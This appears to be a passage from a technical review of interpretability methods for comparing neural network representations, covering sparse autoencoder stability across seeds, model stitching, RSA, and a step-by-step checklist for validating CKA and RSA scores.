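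This only works if the features are sparse, and in Network A they aren't, because every input has both a colour and a shape. An SAE with four features could represent red, blue, circle and square, with two active for each input. But it could also give each input its own feature, such as (1, 1)/√2 for the red circle, with one active at a time. Both versions reconstruct the activations exactly. The L1 penalty per input is 2 for the first and √2 for the second, so training would favour the second, which has no direction for colour.

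A good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, the paper compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The random versions scored about as well on interpretability (0.87, against 0.90 for trained SAEs), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

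### Do SAEs trained from different seeds agree?

If SAEs recover a network's own features, two training runs on the same activations should find the same directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data produce approximately the same directions and feature activations, apart from order and sign.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described SAE training as robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between seeds for larger TopK SAEs. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. By this measure,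 42% of features were shared between SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on Pythia-160M, and 30% between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Many features that appeared in only one SAE still had clear interpretations, so a clear interpretation does not show that another run would find the same direction.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of runs. Part of the difference from the earlier figures may come from the smaller SAEs and a looser matching criterion, which compared only decoder directions and did not require one-to-one pairs.

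Stability also depends on the type of SAE. With a ReLU and an L1 penalty, 81% of features were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK version. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Removing the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But the unstable directions from different runs occupied similar subspaces, so they were not random. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in artificial data with 80 features spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to a plane. The SAEs found the 80 features in almost every run, but a direction in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This resembles the problem that rotation creates for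 CKA, since we can identify the plane but not the directions inside it. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

Comparing seeds can expose features that only look meaningful. When the researchers trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatically generated descriptions could still score well. The check may also come to require less compute. Lim, Dasari and Flint (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that statistics from a single training run can predict which TopK features will be stable. The best predictor was how closely other directions surround a feature's direction, and crowded directions were more likely to reappear.

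Stability does not show that the network uses a feature, so SAE directions must be tested with the same interventions as probe directions. If labels are available, a probe is simpler. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks.

### Model stitching

Stitching, which Almudévar and Ortega used to measure functional similarity, tests whether one network's activations can serve as input to another network's later layers. Training changes only the map between them, T, which is usually affine.

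For Networks A and B, T can be the rotation Q, which turns A's activations exactly into B's. T also matches directions between the networks. If we already know that Network B reads colour along (1, 1)/√2, then Q(1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0) is the corresponding direction in Network A. But if we know neither direction, T does not give us one.

A stitched network can perform well even when the two networks rely on different features. If every circle is red and every square is blue, we can feed the colour network's activations directly into layers that expect shape, and every answer will be correct. Smith and colleagues (2025) showed this problem in trained networks. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) found it again with several ways of training T. They stitched a classifier that relied on coloured pixels added to its images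 into one trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When they stitched at deeper layers, the stitched network's predictions agreed closely with the ordinary classifier's.

To fix this, they started from random noise and adjusted an image until it produced almost the same activations in the first network as a training image did. They then trained T on such images to reproduce the second network's responses, and tested it on ordinary images. In our example, a red circle and a red square produce the same activation in the colour network but different responses in the shape network, so no map can reproduce both responses. With this method, agreement between the pixel classifier and the ordinary one fell quickly to chance. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent standard of functional similarity to check their scores against, and they tested only image classifiers.

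Stitched accuracy also needs to be compared with a suitable baseline. In one experiment on photographs of faces in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), always guessing the most common answer would have achieved 87.6% of the second network's accuracy. Stitching is also related to the similarity scores discussed here. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error after stitching from kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA.

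### What RSA can add

RSA can test whether a known feature shapes the geometry by comparing the measured dissimilarity matrix with one built from the feature alone. For colour, we can use the colour-only network's matrix, which has distances of 0 within a colour and 4 between colours. Its Pearson correlation with Network A's matrix is again 0.5, and the result for shape is the same.

The feature that puts the red circle and the blue square in one group and the other two inputs in another has a correlation of −1 with the measured matrix, because the network places the inputs in each group as far apart as possible. This agrees with the earlier result that no linear decoder can read this feature.

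We can also fit several matrices at once. In our example, the colour matrix plus the shape matrix equals the measured matrix exactly, so a regression gives each a weight of 1. If the colour neuron's responses were twice as large, the weight for colour would be 4. The weights show how much each feature contributes to the distances, which the CKA between two networks does not. Researchers with competing hypotheses can rank the candidate matrices by how well they predict the data. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* reproduces an example that ranks ten models against brain activity.

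Network B gives the same results because its dissimilarity matrix is identical. RSA can therefore support the claim that colour shapes a network's geometry, but it cannot determine whether the colour direction is (1, 0) or (1, 1)/√2. It can also miss a feature with little variance, or attribute one feature's effect to another feature correlated with it.

### What to check after computing a CKA or RSA score

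A researcher who already has a score can check it in the following order. The first three steps take little compute because they need only the Gram matrices.

1. **Debias the score.** Compute debiased CKA, and repeat the calculation after shuffling the inputs of one network. If the score stays well above the shuffled ones, this rules out the possibility that a high value came only from having few inputs and many neurons.
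2. **Look for outliers.** The diagonal of the centered Gram matrix gives the squared length of each input's activation vector. Recompute the score without the longest vectors, and then without each class or visible cluster in turn. If it barely changes, no single one of these inputs or groups determined it.
3. **Remove the top components.** Take out the largest principal component of each network, then the next few, and recompute each time. A score that stays high rules out the possibility that the networks agree only on those components. A drop is harder to interpret, because the remaining components may be mostly noise.
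4. **Vary the inputs.** Choose inputs in which the suspected features vary independently, such as red squares and blue circles. If the score stays high, the correlation between those features did not cause it. Other confounds may remain.
5. **Add a neuron-matching score.** Compute the soft-matching score, and compute it again after a random rotation. If the original axes score clearly higher, this rules out the possibility that the networks' axes are unrelated. A low value does not show that their features differ, because copied neurons and superposition can also lower it.
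6. **Fit a probe.** Use a ridge penalty and test the probe on new inputs, including some in which related features vary separately. Success rules out the possibility that the feature is linearly unreadable, and gives a candidate direction in each network. Failure may only mean that there were too few training inputs.
7. **Intervene.** Swap activations along the candidate direction, and compare the effect with that of random directions of similar variance. A selective change in the output rules out the possibility that the direction has no effect on it. If nothing changes, remove the direction and fit a new probe before concluding that the network does not need the feature.

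If the score is low, it also helps to fit two linear regressions between steps 3 and 4, one predicting each network's activations from the other's. If both regressions are almost perfectly accurate on new inputs, the low score came from differences in scale or repeated neurons, not from linearly readable information that only one network has.

Brain researchers can usually get as far as step 6. Step 7 requires changing the activity of many neurons in a chosen pattern, which is easy in an artificial network but not with a brain scanner.
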